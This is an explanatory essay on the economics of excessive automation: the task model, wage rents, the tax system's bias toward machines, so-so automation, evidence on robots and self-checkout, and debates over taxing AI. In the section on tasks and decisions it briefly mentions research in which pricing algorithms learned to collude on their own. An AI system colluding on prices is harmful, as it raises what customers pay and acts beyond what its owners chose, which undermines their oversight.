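# Excessive automation in economics and what it shows about delegating judgment to AI

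## What does it mean for a firm to automate too much?

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person used to do. Robots took over much of the welding and painting in factories, and office software took over work from clerks and assistants. American manufacturing had 2.5 industrial robots per thousand workers in 1993 and 20 by 2019, according to Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*. They write that economists usually consider adopting the machines beneficial, even if wages stagnate as a result, and see redistribution, education and training as the right response to the losses.

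Businesses might be adopting automation beyond the socially optimal level, which is what economists mean by excessive automation. The social optimum is the level that maximises total welfare, counting everyone affected, so calling automation excessive means comparing it with that level. Someone who hates talking to a phone menu may have a fair complaint, but to show that the menu is excessive automation, they would also have to consider what it saves, who gets the saving, and what the people who used to answer the phone are doing now.

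### The task model

Most of the economics of excessive automation rests on the task model, which describes production as a set of tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of making a smartphone, which takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, back-office work, advertising, transport and retail. Each of these is a task or a bundle of tasks, and the firm chooses who or what will do each one. For assembly, it could use craft workers, less skilled workers, people working alongside computerised equipment, or robots. In the model, the firm picks the cheapest option.

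"Cheapest" here means cheapest per unit of work, not per hour. If a worker earns *w* an hour and finishes *a* units in that time, and a machine costs *r* an hour and finishes *b* units, the firm automates the task when *r/b* is less than *w/a*. For example, an inspector who earns 20 an hour and checks ten circuit boards in that time costs 2 per board. A scanner that costs 30 an hour and checks twenty boards costs 1.50 per board, so the firm uses the scanner even though it costs more per hour.

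Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first model of this kind to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. Joseph Zeira later built it into a theory of economic growth to explain why some countries stay so much richer than others. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, argues that this is partly because firms adopt inventions that save labour but need more capital only where productivity is high. Where wages are low, workers are still cheaper than the machines. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that this early version implied that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as machines took over more tasks, and nothing like that has happened. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a version in which the economy also keeps creating new tasks for people, and most current work on excessive automation builds on it.

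In the model, "automation" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means moving a task from a person to a machine. A better drill doesn't count, because the worker still does the drilling, and neither does new inventory software that replaces old software, because a machine already had that task. Restrepo explains in a survey of the field that automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The firm's costs fall, which lets it produce more and raises demand (the productivity effect), but workers lose tasks they used to do, which lowers it (the displacement effect). Which effect is larger depends largely on how much cheaper the machine is. At the margin, where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, the worker still loses the whole task but the firm saves almost nothing. Economists call this "so-so" automation.

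The model simplifies a lot. It assumes that machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, although machines can need operators and workers can need tools. It also often treats a task and a job as the same thing, although Nakamura and Zeira give the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. Restrepo reads the evidence as widely supporting the model on the direction of the effects, which is weaker than support for any particular estimate of their size.

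### An example with three numbers

Firms get the choice wrong only if the price they pay for labour differs from what the labour is worth elsewhere, and nothing so far implies that it does.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 for an hour of work that a machine can do for $18. If the worker did not have this job, the hour would be worth $15 in its next best use, which might be another job or time at home. The firm buys the machine and saves $2. Society has spent $18 on metal, electricity and engineering to free an hour worth $15, so it is worse off by $3.

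The worker's pay falls from 20 to 15, a loss of 5. The firm gains only 2 of that. The other 3 is lost because the task is now done in a more expensive way.

Whether the firm automates too much depends on what the machine costs. If it costs 12, the firm saves 8 and the worker still loses 5. Society gains 3, so the firm should automate even though the worker's loss is the same. If the machine costs 22, the firm keeps the worker. The firm automates too much only when the machine costs between 15, the value of the worker's time, and 20, the wage.

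Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, prove the general result that, in an economy with many tasks and many kinds of worker, firms automate inefficiently wherever the wage cost of a task exceeds the machine cost and the machine cost exceeds what the workers could produce elsewhere. They call the part of the wage above the worker's next best option a rent. It can come from bargaining, licensing rules, social norms about pay, or efficiency wages, which employers deliberately set above the going rate so that people work hard and stay. In the example the wage is a third higher than the next best option, which is close to what they find in American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that automation pushed people out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35% above their opportunity cost.

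### Externalities, and what a lost wage proves

The worker's loss of 5 does not appear in the firm's accounts. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the decision-maker does not pay for or receive. The usual example, and the one *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) starts from, is pollution. A factory counts its own costs but not the laundry bills, illness and lost tourism its pollution causes, so it produces too much.

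The textbook definition of an externality does not cover every layoff. Hindriks and Myles, in their chapter *Externalities*, count only effects that reach people directly. An oil refinery that pollutes a river imposes an externality on the fishery downstream. If the refinery's output instead changes the price of oil and raises the fishery's fuel bill, the harm is a pecuniary externality, meaning one that works only through prices or wages. In a competitive market, pecuniary externalities cause no inefficiency. In their example, a student who chooses economics over law slightly lowers the pay of all other economists and ignores this effect. But employers gain what the economists lose, so the government has no reason to ration places.

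The British economist Arthur Pigou applied much the same reasoning to machinery a century ago. Some writers of the time held that the owners of a new machine should pay for the value it destroys in old ones, so that a railway company, for example, would owe compensation to canal owners. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou called this a "somewhat specious fallacy", because customers gain whatever the owners of the old plant lose through lower prices. He criticized towns that put off electric lighting until the municipal gasworks wore out.

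Carry this over to workers and it becomes clear why, in an ideal market, a lost wage is not by itself a sign of inefficiency. By an ideal market economists mean roughly one with competition everywhere and wages equal to what people's time is worth elsewhere. Put the wage in the example at 15. Now the firm turns down the machine that costs 18, as it should, and buys the one that costs 12, as it also should, and the worker finds another job at about the same pay. If a great many firms automate at once, the going wage may slip from 15 to 14. Everyone who does that kind of work is then poorer by 1 an hour, and everyone who hires them is richer by 1 an hour. This can be a hardship, and it can be unfair, and there may be an excellent case for taxing the winners to help the losers. It still would not mean that the firms had bought too many machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo prove a related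 result: if taxes on labour and capital are at their best levels, and the labour market has the same imperfections in every task, a planner would leave firms' automation decisions alone. (Actual taxes may favour machines, which is a separate route to excess.)

The first version of the example, with the wage at 20, differs because the gains don't match the losses: the worker loses 5 and the firm gains 2. The harm looks merely pecuniary at first glance because it also comes through a wage.

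Pigou proposed correcting for harms to others that a decision-maker ignores with a tax equal to the harm, now called a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the right tax is 5 for each automated hour, the amount the worker loses. The machine that costs 18 then costs 23 with the tax, so the firm keeps the worker. The machine that costs 12 then costs 17, so the firm still buys it. A tax of 3, the size of society's loss from the machine that costs 18, would stop the firm from buying that machine but not one that costs 16, which is also wasteful.

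One objection is that the worker could offer to do the job for 17. The firm would pay less than the machine costs, the worker would get more than 15, and no tax would be needed. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often bargain their way out of an externality like this. Helbling says this requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no important facts known to only one side. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede the point for labour markets in which firms and workers strike fully efficient bargains, since their result requires wages to be at least partly stuck. Wages are sometimes stuck for good reason. If the firm pays 20 because people slack off at 17, an offer to work for 17 is worth less than it sounds, and a national union contract or a licensing board may rule it out. But where workers can make such offers and firms can trust them, the inefficiency in the example disappears.

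### Too much for whom?

So far we have compared the firm's choices with the social optimum. People who say that companies automate too much often use a different standard, and two of these are easy to confuse with the social optimum.

One benchmark is the level of automation that would maximise the combined profits of all the firms in a sector, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) call the cooperative optimum in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They distinguish this from the level a planner would choose if workers' incomes also counted. A firm's own choice can differ from the cooperative optimum because workers are also customers. Suppose there are ten identical firms, and when one of them automates a task, the workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces the ten firms' combined revenue by 4. The firm that automates saves 2 and bears a tenth of the lost revenue, 0.4, so it gains 1.6 and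 has reason to proceed. If all ten do the same, each saves 2 but loses 4 in revenue, leaving them all worse off than if none had automated. The owners are harmed too, unlike in the 20/18/15 case.

The other standard is what is best for the firm itself. Suppose a manager buys a machine expecting it to cost 18, but repairs, retraining and spoiled output bring the cost to 22. By this standard, the firm has automated too much. This can happen without any externality, and a Pigouvian tax is an odd remedy because the firm already pays for its own mistake and had every reason to avoid it. Better information or better managers might help.

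One purchase can fail all three tests or only one, and we can't learn much about one test from evidence about another. For example, we can't conclude that robots harm society from a study that finds firms regret buying them, or expect regret because a model shows robots harming society.

### Tasks and decisions

A dishwasher automates the task of cleaning plates, but whoever loads it still decides which plates to clean and when. Delegation means giving a person or machine the power to decide, not only to carry out a task. A parent who sends a teenager to the supermarket with money and no shopping list has delegated the decision about what the family eats that week, whereas a teenager with a list would only be running an errand.

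Automating work and handing over a decision can happen separately. The shopping involved no machine, and the dishwasher decides nothing that matters. A shop that now has a program set its prices instead of an employee has done both at once. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention research in which pricing algorithms spontaneously learned to collude. If a shop's program does that, its customers pay more, though the owner may never have chosen to overcharge them.

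In practice, tasks and decisions are hard to separate. Driving a taxi is a task, but it includes choosing the route. A manager may keep the right to decide while approving whatever the program recommends, which economists describe as a gap between formal and real authority. The distinction still matters, because the task model depends on the worker and the machine doing the same thing. If both produce the same weld, only the cost is left to compare. But two teenagers sent shopping without a list will buy different things. Someone who hands over a decision therefore has to consider what the other party will choose and whether anyone will check, as well as what the arrangement costs.

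Economists have developed several models of why firms might automate more than is best for society, with varying amounts of evidence behind them. Some people now make a further claim about AI, that firms and individuals will delegate more judgment and control to it than is good for others or for themselves. It is much less clear whether the models support this claim. By analogy with excessive automation, over-delegation means handing over more decisions, or checking them less, than is best by a stated benchmark.

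## How does the tax system push firms toward machines?

In the last section's example, a firm bought a wasteful machine because it paid its worker more than the worker's time was worth elsewhere. Taxes can cause the same waste even when wages are right. An American employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's salary, and the clerk pays payroll and income tax on it too, but software that does the same work is taxed very little. The economist Raghuram Rajan notes in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* that US firms pay social security contributions for every worker but not for AI.

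Acemoglu and colleagues measure this gap using effective tax rates, the share of the return to labour or capital that goes to all relevant taxes after deductions. They put the rate at 25.5% for labour and, since a 2017 tax reform, at about 5% for equipment and software.

### An example with taxes

Suppose a task takes 100 worth of labour or 110 worth of machinery before tax, and taxes simply add 25.5% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of machinery. The firm would pay 125.5 for the worker or 115.5 for the machine, so it picks the machine and saves 10, even though the machine uses 10 more in resources. The government collects 5.5 instead of 25.5. Of the 20 it loses, 10 goes to the firm and 10 is wasted on the extra resources. The worker may lose nothing if another job pays the same.

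The waste comes from the difference between the rates. If the government taxed both at 15%, the worker would cost 115 and the machine 126.5, and the firm would keep the worker, as it would with no tax at all. At 25.5% and 5%, it buys any machine that costs less than about 119.5. (The same difference makes it more expensive to pay people to check a machine's work.)

The example probably understates the gap because it treats taxes as mark-ups. The 25.5% tax on labor is a share of what the employer spends, so a worker who receives 100 after tax costs the firm about 134. The tax on capital falls only on the return left after depreciation, which is a small part of a machine's yearly cost. If a machine loses 14% of its value a year and has to earn its investors 4%, a 5% tax on the return raises its yearly cost by only about 1%.

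### Where the two rates come from

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the tax on labour as the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker doesn't get. Payroll taxes are 15.3% of salary, and income tax averages about 10% for earners below the 95th percentile. They leave out the top earners because most jobs at risk of automation are in the middle of the earnings distribution. They also assume that workers value a dollar of employer-paid benefits at 65 cents, and they count the other 35 cents as a tax.

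This gives a rate of 25.5%. People who find work often also lose public benefits, which in effect taxes work further. An earlier study put the public cost of someone being out of work at about $4,900 a year, or roughly 8% of average pay, and adding this brings the rate to 33.5%. Brookings gave a third figure, "above 28.5 percent", in a summary of the work of Acemoglu and colleagues published before a conference in March 2020. The summary's other numbers also differ from the published ones, so 28.5% looks like a draft estimate and not the rate with benefits included.

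The effective tax rate on capital is the share of a machine's earnings, after depreciation, that goes to taxes instead of the investor. If the machine earns 5% a year and the investor keeps 4%, the effective rate is 20%. Corporate income tax and personal taxes on dividends, interest and capital gains raise the rate, and deductions lower it. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the rate separately for corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves, and for investments financed with shares or with debt, and then average the results. They use the corporate tax rate that companies actually paid, which was 17.5% in 2018, rather than the official rate of 21%.

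The most important deduction is for depreciation. A business deducts wages from its taxable profit at once, but under the ordinary rules it deducts the cost of a machine over several years. For a machine with a ten-year tax life, bought mid-year, it can deduct 10% of the price in the first year, 18% in the second and 14.4% in the third. Bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct a large part of the price immediately. Congress introduced it at 30% in 2002 as a stimulus measure and later raised it to 50%. The 2017 tax reform raised it to 100%, known as full expensing.

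Full expensing cancels the corporate tax on an ordinary investment. Suppose a profitable company that pays tax at 21% buys a machine for 100. Deducting the full price immediately saves it 21 in tax, so it has put in 79. A year later the machine brings in 105, the government takes 21% of that, and the company keeps 82.95. That is 5% more than it put in, the same return it would have earned with no corporate tax, because the government in effect paid the same share of the price as it took of the proceeds. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can also deduct the interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

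By these calculations, the effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 reform, while the rate on labour barely changed. More generous depreciation explains about half of the fall up to the 2010s. In 2014, the Congressional Budget Office estimated higher rates for capital, partly because it used the official corporate rate and ignored bonus depreciation, which Congress might not have renewed.

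That second reason no longer applies. The bonus began to shrink after a few years, but Congress permanently restored it to 100% in 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The centre also gives 5% as the rate on software and equipment "today". It did not recalculate this figure, which is the estimate for the years just after the 2017 reform, but the deduction behind it is back in force.

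### What the best taxes would be

A government that needs money has to tax something, and it may have good reason to tax labour and capital at different rates. A standard result in economics is that it should put lower taxes on things whose supply shrinks more when taxed. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, here the percentage by which people supply more labour or capital when they keep 1% more of the return. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the best tax rate on capital, *t*, satisfies

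*t* / (1 − *t*) = *m* / *e*

where *e* is the elasticity and *m* reflects how badly the government needs the revenue. With their figures, *m* works out at about 0.236. They set the elasticity of capital at 0.65, so the right-hand side is 0.363 and the best tax on capital is 26.65%.

The elasticity of labour is 0.7, which alone would give almost the same tax rate as for capital. But the formula for labour subtracts a further term, about 0.115, because wages are above workers' next best option and so too few people have jobs even without taxes. The model sets this gap at 15%, based on studies that find lasting earnings losses of between 5% and 25% among people who lose their jobs. The best tax on labour is then 18.22%. In the 2010s the actual rates were 25.5% on labour and 10% on capital, so labour was taxed too heavily and capital far too lightly.

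Moving from those rates to the best ones would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, raise employment by 4.02% and raise labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. Counting lost benefits as a tax on work raises the employment gain to 6.07%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption, because the new workers also give up time they value. All these simulations start from the 10% rate on capital, not the later 5%.

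The model also suggests that Congress chose an expensive way to create jobs. The capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1%, at roughly $163,000 in lost revenue per job. A payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56%, at about $46,000 per job. Both kinds of cut make hiring more attractive, but the capital tax cuts also encouraged firms to automate.

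### When a tax on automation helps

As the last section noted, the government has no reason to interfere with automation when taxes on labour and capital are both at their best levels. But cutting taxes on labour is hard because, as Wenger (2026) notes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, they raise two-thirds of US federal revenue. Raising taxes on capital may drive investment abroad, and capital owners have political influence. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when either reform isn't possible, a separate tax on automation can help.

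Their argument depends on so-so automation, which saves the firm almost nothing. Society therefore loses almost nothing if the firm keeps the worker, and if taxes have already pushed employment too low, it gains much more than it loses. The best automation tax in the model is 10.15%, so a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts the cost by more than 10.15%. The table compares the results of this tax, with and without other changes, with those of the tax system of the 2010s.

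| Reform | Employment | Labour's share of income | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |
| Automation tax of 10.15% alone | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |
| Automation tax of 13.07%, labour tax cut to 24.89% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.18% |

An automation tax raises labour's share of income more than the best taxes do, but it raises welfare much less. A government that judged reforms by labour's share alone would therefore choose the automation tax, which is the worse reform.

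In the third row, the tax on capital is cut even though it was already too low, because firms make two different choices about machines. A parcel company first decides whether people or machines will sort its parcels. If it chooses machines, it then decides how many to buy. At that point, extra sorting machines take nobody's job, and the company needs more drivers to deliver the extra parcels. A general tax on capital discourages both choices, while an automation tax targets only the first, which also makes it different from a tax on all robots. Where machines are far better than people at a task, in the model, it may even be best to subsidise them.

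### Objections to the estimates

The size of these results depends heavily on the elasticity of capital. The economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick, who commented at Brookings on the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, both thought its elasticity of 0.65 might be too low. Katz pointed out that investors can move their money abroad, and Zwick cited a study of bonus depreciation that put the elasticity between 6 and 14. Another participant, Robert Hall, said that if the elasticity were infinite, as some theories assume, the best tax on capital would be about 10%, which is what the US charged in the 2010s.

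Acemoglu replied that the supply of capital to a single firm may be very elastic, but the supply to the whole economy depends on how much people save, and the best estimates of that elasticity are around 0.7. These mostly come from changes to wealth taxes in small European countries. Longer-run estimates for the very wealthy are higher, at about 1.15, and Hall argued that wealthy people supply most of the capital. The finding that the US taxes labour too heavily holds at an elasticity of 1, but is much less secure at the values Zwick cited.

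Zwick also objected that the model has an imperfect labour market but a perfect capital market, although many firms struggle to raise money for good investments. In a test in the published version that makes both markets equally imperfect, the gains in employment and welfare are about half as large. Katz noted that American workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades. If wages are now closer to what workers could earn elsewhere, one reason to tax labour lightly has weakened.

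Bonus depreciation may also be too small to matter much. Zwick argued that it is worth little when interest rates are low, because it changes when a firm takes its deductions but not how much it deducts. At 4% interest, deducting the full cost of a $100 machine at once instead of over the ten-year schedule is worth slightly less than $3 to a firm taxed at 21%. This can still halve the effective tax rate, because the return being taxed is only a few dollars a year. But a firm choosing between a machine and a worker compares their total costs, so a 3% saving on the machine changes only close decisions. Most of the gap in the earlier example comes from the taxes on labour.

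There is also little direct evidence that these taxes cause automation. Olivier Blanchard said at the conference that he had hoped for some, since tax rates differ between countries and industries and firms should respond by choosing different technologies. The evidence Zwick could cite on bonus depreciation doesn't show a general loss of jobs. Firms that bought more equipment because of it paid more in total wages, and employment in local labour markets stayed the same or rose. One study did find that these firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that the tax break destroys jobs overall, so evidence against that idea doesn't refute their argument. In their model, cutting taxes on capital also raises employment, but by less than spending the same money on lower payroll taxes would.

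Katz added evidence from France, where automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. A factory that refuses a machine that would save it a little money may lose its customers to a foreign rival, and then all its jobs. The simulations don't include this risk.

Both discussants doubted that governments could administer the automation tax. Tax officials can tell a building from a computer, but they can't tell software that replaces a clerk from software that helps one. Katz expected firms to relabel their purchases, and Zwick pointed out that they already do. A consulting industry helps companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment so that those parts qualify for bonus depreciation. Katz also warned that it is hard to know in advance which machines are only slightly better than workers. Self-driving trucks might look like a small saving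 at first but later make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets open up. He preferred to subsidize the wages of workers at risk. Acemoglu accepted that the practical side needed more thought, and said that if an automation tax is impractical, governments should reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes.

### The Tax Foundation's case for full expensing

The Tax Foundation, a think tank in Washington, rejects that advice too. In its paper *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson argues that firms deduct wages immediately, so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two alike. He is right about the corporate income tax. But the gap that Acemoglu and colleagues measure comes largely from payroll taxes and the worker's own income tax, which immediate deduction doesn't change. Whether the treatment is equal depends on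 whether one counts only the corporate tax or everything the government collects when a firm hires someone.

Watson also doubts that the US taxes capital more lightly than labour. He cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that put the average tax on labour only slightly above the average tax on capital in 2018. But he also explains that averages are a poor guide to a new investment, because full expensing reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero. The machines in dispute are close to breaking even, so his second point undermines the first. Averages include the tax on large profits, and that tax can be high without affecting whether a firm replaces a worker.

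His stronger evidence is a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, though there were some signs of harm to low-skilled workers. The foundation's own model predicts that permanent bonus depreciation, combined with immediate deductions for research, would raise long-run output by 1.1% and add 230,000 full-time jobs. Again, this doesn't show whether cutting labour taxes by the same amount would create more jobs.

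### Should governments tax automation at all?

Many economists start from the view that governments shouldn't tax the things firms use in production. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made the classic case for this in 1971. If the government taxes ovens, bakeries will use fewer ovens and more labour than they should, and the country will get less bread from the same resources. The government would do better to tax bread, or the incomes of workers and owners, because bakeries could then produce as efficiently as possible and there would be more to share out. This holds even if the government cares a great deal about inequality, as long as it can set the other taxes freely. Acemoglu and colleagues' result fits this theory, since their automation tax is useful only when the government can't set the other taxes properly.

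Inequality can also justify an exception. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) divide workers into those with routine jobs, which robots can do, and everyone else. An ordinary income tax depends on what people earn, not on their type of job. A robot tax raises the wages of routine workers, which gives the government another way to narrow the gap. If everyone also receives the same cash payment from the government, a robot tax is worthwhile as long as robots do only part of the routine work. Once they do all of it, there are no routine wages left to raise and the tax only reduces output. They also find that combining a robot tax with a more progressive version of today's income tax would reduce inequality much less efficiently than redesigning the income tax.

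Their argument would hold even if every machine were efficient, because they aim to help the people who lose from automation. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning have studied the same problem for robots and foreign trade together, and *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) uses the task model to develop a theory of the best taxes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax automation for a different reason, which is that firms that lay off workers take customers away from other firms.

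Recent models differ on whether the exception matters in practice. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, simulate the US economy after a rise in the productivity of automation and find that the best robot tax is zero. The tax helps unskilled workers, but over time the lost investment outweighs that benefit, and the government does better by cutting taxes on unskilled wages and especially on consumption. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office and professional workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which the study suggests could happen soon.

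Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write that governments are usually advised to raise money mainly by taxing earnings and consumption, but they argue that advanced AI may erode the first tax base and then the second. Governments would then have to tax capital, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that this may require international agreement, because capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do.

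Politicians in the US have begun to propose taxes on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has called for a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that a language model processes. Rajan also suggests a token tax, which would start low and rise with experience, to offset the payroll taxes that firms owe only for people. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* objects that such plans wrongly assume that labour must lose whatever capital gains. A token tax would be easier to run than the automation tax in the model, because nobody would have to decide which tasks people still do nearly as well as machines. But it would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to treat more patients, and on work that AI already does far better than people.

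## What is so-so automation, and is AI an example?

The case for an automation tax is strongest for so-so automation, where the machines are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that such machines threaten jobs and wages more than highly productive ones do. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced many human representatives. People generally think it is poor, so it has probably raised productivity little.

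### Why a better machine can be better for workers

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, ten on each of ten tasks, and wages are its only cost. It buys a machine that can do one of the tasks, and ten people lose their work. This displacement effect is the same size whether the machine is 2% cheaper than the workers or 60% cheaper.

The productivity effect differs between the two machines. The task makes up a tenth of the firm's costs, so the machine that is 2% cheaper cuts total costs by 0.2%, and the one that is 60% cheaper cuts them by 6%. Suppose the firm passes the saving on to its customers, who buy 2% more for every 1% off the price. With the first machine, sales rise by 0.4% and the other nine tasks need about 90 people. With the second, sales rise by 12% and those tasks need about 101. Both machines replace ten workers, but with the better one the firm ends up employing more people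 than it started with.

That result depends on the customers. If they bought only 1% more for every 1% off the price, the firm would need about 95 people with the better machine. Jobs would still disappear, but only about half as many as with the worse one. (The example leaves out the people who build the machines.)

Wages matter too, because the same machine saves more when it replaces expensive workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. Firms in those three countries were short of middle-aged production workers.

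### When a small saving is a waste

As in the earlier examples, buying the so-so machine is wasteful only if taxes or high wages make labour cost the firm more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and could produce 74 elsewhere, close to the average for automated jobs given in the first section. A machine that costs 98 saves the firm 2 but leaves society 24 worse off. A machine that costs 40 saves the firm 60 and leaves society 34 better off. The distortion is 26 in both cases, but only the second machine saves the firm enough to outweigh it.

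### New tasks

The third effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the reinstatement effect, is the rise in demand for labour when technology creates new tasks for people. Computers replaced some clerical work, for example, but also created jobs in database design and computer security. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

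The mechanisation of American farming shows how the effects combine. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the share of farm income going to labour fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still rose as the economy shifted toward industry, which paid workers a larger share of its income. That share grew from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs.

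Nobody records displacement and new tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers. They estimate how much of the change in this share comes from changes in the prices of labour and capital, then attribute the remaining change to displacement if it is negative and to new tasks if it is positive. The table gives their main results for the US. The wage bill is the total that private employers pay for labour, divided here by the population.

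| Average yearly change | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, new tasks raised the demand for labour as much as displacement reduced it. In the second, displacement had a stronger effect and new tasks had a weaker one, which together reduced the demand for labour by about 10% over thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed, which is less surprising if many of the machines firms installed were so-so rather than highly productive.

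These estimates are indirect, though. If firms raised their profit margins, labour's share would fall, and the method could wrongly count this as automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge the problem, but support their reading by showing that industries with more robots or more routine jobs had larger shifts against labour, and that industries with more new job titles had shifts in its favour. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research, also warns that the ways technology creates jobs are hard to separate in the data.

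### What robots did to jobs

*Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, provides the best-known evidence that displacement can outweigh productivity. They compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, based on how many jobs each had in industries that later installed a lot of robots, such as car making. They used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict where American firms would install them, so that purely American problems in those industries would not distort the results.

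They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the job losses at about 400,000. The losses were larger in the areas that got the robots, because buyers elsewhere share the benefit of cheaper goods. Before 1990, employment and wages in the most exposed areas had followed similar trends to those elsewhere, and the effect of robots was separate from that of imports from China and Mexico.

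Studies of individual firms report much more positive results. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20–25% within four years and employed about 10% more people. Noahpinion's 2024 essay *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* even claims that basically every later study contradicted the commuting-zone results.

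This is too strong, because a firm with robots can grow by taking customers from firms without them. The Spanish study also found substantial job losses at firms that didn't adopt robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French adopters hired more people while their competitors shrank, and that employment in the industry overall fell. The 17-country study from the last section, which found no fall in total hours worked, is a better challenge because it isn't limited to the firms that gained from robots.

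Neither kind of study settles whether firms bought too many robots. A fall in local employment shows that displacement was larger than the productivity effect in that area. To show waste, researchers would also need to know how much the robots saved and what the displaced workers could produce elsewhere.

### Self-checkout

Self-checkout kiosks are a more familiar example. In a passage from their book *Power and Progress*, which Gans quotes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson describe companies rushing to install kiosks that don't work well and don't improve service. They expect AI to bring more automation of this kind. They argue that people are already good at most of what they do, so a machine that simply takes over a job has little room to do it better.

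It is hard to say whether self-checkout is excessive, because that depends on what the kiosks cost, how much theft they allow, whether customers wait less and what else the cashiers could be doing. Self-checkout is also unusual for automation because the customer takes over much of the cashier's work. If shoppers dislike this and prices don't fall to make up for it, the shop has moved part of its costs onto them.

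Joshua Gans, an economist who writes about AI, doubts that so-so AI is common. A company usually has to change many other things to make use of AI, and he argues that it will do so only for a large gain. This seems right for a hospital that would have to reorganise how it makes diagnoses, but it is less convincing for a company adding a chatbot to its website, which takes very little reorganising.

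### Is innovation biased toward replacing workers?

The same distortions that affect which machines firms buy may also affect what inventors work on. Take the worker from the first section, who costs 20 an hour but whose time is worth 15 elsewhere. An inventor can profit from a machine that does this job for 18, although society loses 3 an hour when firms use it. Another inventor has an idea for a new job in which the same worker would produce work worth 17 an hour. Society would gain 2 an hour, but no employer will pay 20 for that work, so the idea isn't developed.

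Acemoglu and Restrepo think something like this has happened in the US. They blame the tax advantages of equipment, the influence of large technology companies that employ few people, and falling government support for long-term research. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that computers made automation cheaper or inventors ran out of good ideas for new tasks. They find this less plausible but don't test the two explanations against each other.

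Noahpinion offers a third reason why people who build AI talk so much about replacing workers: existing jobs are much easier to imagine than new ones. Factory owners had the same trouble with electricity. They could buy it from the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners had just swapped the steam engine for an electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned factories around many small motors, and the new factories also needed new kinds of workers. If this is the problem with AI, developers are overlooking profitable products that competitors have a strong incentive to build. Competition has a harder time correcting the effects of taxes and high wages, because they make the wrong inventions profitable.

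### The 2024 forecast for AI

In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu warned that AI might automate work excessively without making it more productive, though he said there was no conclusive evidence that such harms were imminent or substantial. He estimated AI's effect on productivity in a 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*.

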